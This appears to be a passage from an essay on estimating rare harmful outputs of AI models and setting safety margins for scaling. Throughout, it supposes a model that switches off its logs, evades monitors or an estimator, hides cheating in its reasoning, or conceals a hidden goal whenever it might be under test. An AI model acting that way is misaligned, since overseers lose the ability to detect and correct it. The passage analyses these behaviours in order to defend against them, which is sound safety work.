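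Much faster computers have since made very large simulated tests practical. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that their basic message was still valid, because more of the doubt now concerns the test itself. The same doubt applies to AI, where developers often use another program to judge a model's behaviour. If that program notices only half of all disabled logs, three million apparently clean tasks support a limit of 1 in 500,000 instead of 1 in a million. If it always misses one way of disabling the log, no number of tasks can support a limit.

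### Estimating outputs too rare to see

AI developers can record everything that happens inside a model, which gives them an advantage over people who can only watch a system from outside. Researchers have begun to use these records to estimate how often a model will produce an output they have never seen it produce.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often transformers with one to four layers would choose a particular token when given random text of several kinds. The true probabilities, which they measured with over 4 billion inputs, ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have missed the token.

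One approach was importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the output more likely and then corrects for how overrepresented they are. Suppose 1 in 100 of the chosen inputs produces the output, and each of those inputs is 10,000 times more common in the chosen set than in ordinary use. The estimated probability in ordinary use is then 1 in a million.

The other approach used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Wu and Hilton split the activations from each run into two parts and recombined the parts from different runs. This gave over 4 billion artificial combinations from 65,000 real ones, but it assumed that the two parts vary independently. Importance sampling gave better estimates than this approach, and both beat ordinary sampling.

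Wu and Hilton remained interested in activations because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the output, which may be impossible. They gave the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash. The probability of that hash is still easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

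*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tests a newer activation method on the same small models. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, the researchers might keep the 10% of activations that come closest to producing the output, generate variations on them, and again keep the closest 10%. If they reach the output after six such steps, its estimated probability is 1 in a million.

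The new method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. Wu and Hilton's activation method tended to overestimate, so it did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, and a developer might reasonably prefer it for catastrophic harms. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs, which would be the most misleading answer in a safety case.

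Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not guarantees. Their method can find activations that no real text would produce, and it relies on a simplified description of how activations vary. Nobody has shown that it works on large models or on harms that take many steps.

A more ambitious approach avoids sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple networks with random weights. They calculated how each layer changes the averages, correlations and some more complicated statistics of the activations, without running inputs through the network. They proved that, under certain conditions, the advantage over sampling grows with width for networks of a fixed depth.

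The advantage was greatest for rare events. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the calculation took about as much compute as 5,695 samples. It estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30 per cent. A set of 5,695 samples would have about a 1 per cent chance of containing one such event.

This result is the best evidence so far that understanding a network's mechanism can replace very many tests. But the networks were untrained, and their inputs followed a bell curve. Training gives the weights a structure that the calculation doesn't account for, and Wu and colleagues list trained networks as a key open challenge.

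Progress on full-sized chat models has been more modest but more immediately useful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) estimated how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a particular request, matching the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that innocuous changes in wording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one request is of little use for predicting the probability when the same request is worded differently.

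The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants to go further. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. This could remove dangers that never appear during ordinary training. But the model might learn to make the estimate wrong instead of becoming safer, just as a model may learn to hide its cheating when training rewards or penalizes its written reasoning. ARC therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate even when a model is trained against it, but nobody has yet built one for a large model.

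### A margin for an AI forecast

For less extreme claims, developers could set a margin from past errors, as nuclear engineers do. The following numbers are illustrative, because no developer has published a record of such errors for harmful behaviour.

Suppose a developer has made 30 forecasts of how often various models would misbehave. Each forecast extended a curve to ten times the compute, and the developer wrote it down before training the larger model. Because the rates vary widely, the developer measures each error as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the measured rate to the predicted rate. The errors average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, so a typical forecast is off by a factor of about two.

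For 30 results, the tolerance factor is about 2.22. This gives 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of similar forecasts will be too low by no more than a factor of

10^(2.22 × 0.3) ≈ 4.6

If the next forecast is 1 in 100,000, the developer can therefore claim a rate below about 1 in 21,600.

Before using this margin, the developer should apply some of the checks that Kaizer and colleagues describe for reactor models. The 30 forecasts should cover behaviours and training methods like those in the new claim, and none of the results should have influenced the formula. The developer should also check whether any group of forecasts, such as those for behaviours that take many steps, was consistently too low. Thirty forecasts about the same two models would be much weaker evidence than forecasts about 30 different models, because anything unusual about a model would affect all its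 results.

If the record passes these checks, it supports a forecast for another similar tenfold step, but not for a thousandfold one. If the errors in the three tenfold steps were independent, the margin would grow from 4.6 to about 14. If a wrong slope caused the same error in all three, the margin would grow to about 100, and the forecast of 1 in 100,000 would support a limit of only 1 in 1,000. The developer has no record of thousandfold forecasts to show which margin is right, and even a margin of 100 doesn't allow for a break in the trend.

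A new training method could change the rate even if the model's size stayed the same, so the developer can't use forecast errors from the old method to estimate how wrong the next forecast might be. The developer would need new tests, as engineers do for a new fuel assembly.

### Four claims compared

The need for theory varies greatly between claims about the same model.

| Claim | What a fit must supply | What partial theory must supply | What knowledge of the mechanism must supply |
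|---|---|---|---|
| The next run will reach a given loss | A curve and a record of its errors | Settings that make small and large runs comparable | Nothing |
| The next model will stay below a capability threshold | The trend in that skill, with a margin | Which simpler skills or internal changes come first | A reason to rule out a sudden rise before the next test |
| A harmful output will occur in fewer than 1 in a million uses | Rates for the harms that tests can detect | Which features of real use matter, and whether safeguards fail together | Estimates for outputs too rare to sample |
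| The model has no hidden goals | Very little | Which kinds of training produce such goals | Signs inside the model that would differ if it had one |

Forecasts of the next run's loss already work well without a derivation, as OpenAI showed with GPT-4. If a forecast is wrong, the developer finds out as soon as the run ends.

A capability threshold needs more care because a small error in a flat curve can move the crossing point a long way. The developer can avoid some of this difficulty by predicting the next model's score instead of the size at which a model will cross the threshold. The forecast then only has to hold until the developer can test that model. Theory helps most if it identifies something to measure in the meantime, such as the separate steps of a dangerous task.

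For a rare harmful output, the model may not have to meet the limit on its own. Suppose the model switches off the log in 1 task in 10,000, and a separate monitor misses 1 in 100 disabled logs. If the two fail independently, the log is disabled without being noticed in 1 task in a million.

But Littlewood and Strigini warn that separately built programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Suppose 1 per cent of tasks are difficult, and the model switches off the log in 1 in 100 of those and never in the others. Suppose also that the monitor misses every failure on difficult tasks and none elsewhere. The model still fails in 1 task in 10,000, and the monitor still has a 1 per cent miss rate across all tasks. But because all the model's failures are on difficult tasks, the monitor catches none of them, and the combined failure rate is 100 times higher than the developer calculated. Knowing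 why each safeguard fails may therefore be more useful than a more precise estimate of how often it fails.

The hardest claim to support is that a model has no hidden goals. A model with a hidden goal could behave well whenever it might be under test, so a long record of good behaviour can't distinguish it from a model without one. The 3/n rule doesn't help either, because it assumes that the tests resemble later use.

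Wu and Hilton suggest that a developer could define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model might meet in use, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action across the whole distribution. If the inputs that reveal the hidden goal had a combined probability of 1 in a trillion, the developer would have to detect a risk that small. The definition of catastrophe would also have to be so strict that the model couldn't meet it by accident. Current methods are far from achieving this for large models. In *returning to arc*, ARC's executive director calls the wider plan to detect misalignment from mechanistic explanations "an ambitious bet".

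This claim also differs in kind from a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar distinction for software. Evidence that programmers have removed every bug raises the probability that a program is perfect, but doesn't show how often it will fail if it isn't. A developer might likewise become 90 per cent confident that a model has no hidden goal and still know nothing about how much harm it would do if it had one. Until interpretability improves a great deal, developers can more realistically claim that other protections would limit the damage even if the model did have such a goal.

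### Scaling in stages

If past errors support only a tenfold forecast, the logging developer could replace the thousandfold jump with three tenfold steps. After each step, the developer would measure the rate, update the curve and decide whether to continue. If the rate keeps doubling, the illustrative margin of 4.6 would give the following forecasts.

| Compute relative to the largest small run | Forecast rate | Rate with the margin | Below the limit of 1 in 5,000? |
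|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 8,600 | Yes |
| 100 times | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 4,300 | No |
| 1,000 times | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,200 | No |

The developer could therefore justify the first step but not the next, even if the trend continued exactly as expected. To justify the last step, the developer would have to reduce the typical error of a tenfold forecast from a factor of 2 to about 1.35. The developer could also make the behaviour rarer, but training against the behaviour might make the old record irrelevant.

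Staging only works if the developer decides beforehand when to stop. A reasonable rule would be to stop if the measured rate exceeds the forecast plus its margin, since this suggests the trend no longer holds, or if the next forecast plus its margin exceeds the limit. Without a rule, a company that has already paid for two stages will be tempted to justify a third, much as NASA found reasons to keep flying with damaged O-rings.

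Smaller steps give earlier warning but use more compute. If the final run uses 1,000 times the starting compute, two intermediate runs at 10 and 100 times add 11 per cent to the compute for the final run. If the developer doubled the compute each time instead, the nine intermediate runs would together use about as much as the final one.

Engineers have long improved machines in small steps, and Littlewood and Strigini think this can build justified trust. But each version has to run long enough to establish a track record, and engineers need to understand how changing one part affects the rest. Strengthening one part of a structure, for example, can shift the load to a part that can't bear it. A larger AI model is harder to assess in this way because training changes all its parts at once.

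The greatest weakness of staging is that a dangerous change may happen within a single step. Suppose the rate is 1 in 40,000 at one stage and then starts to grow 100-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. It would reach 1 in 400 after a tenfold step, but only 1 in 10,000 after a doubling. If the change were sharp enough, even a doubling would be too large a step.

If a model disabled logs, the developer would probably find out in testing and lose little more than the cost of the run. Staging protects much less if a model could cause irreversible harm during training or testing, or if it behaved well until the tests ended. So the developer should keep each new model on isolated servers, with a separate system recording what it does, even when the forecast is reassuring.
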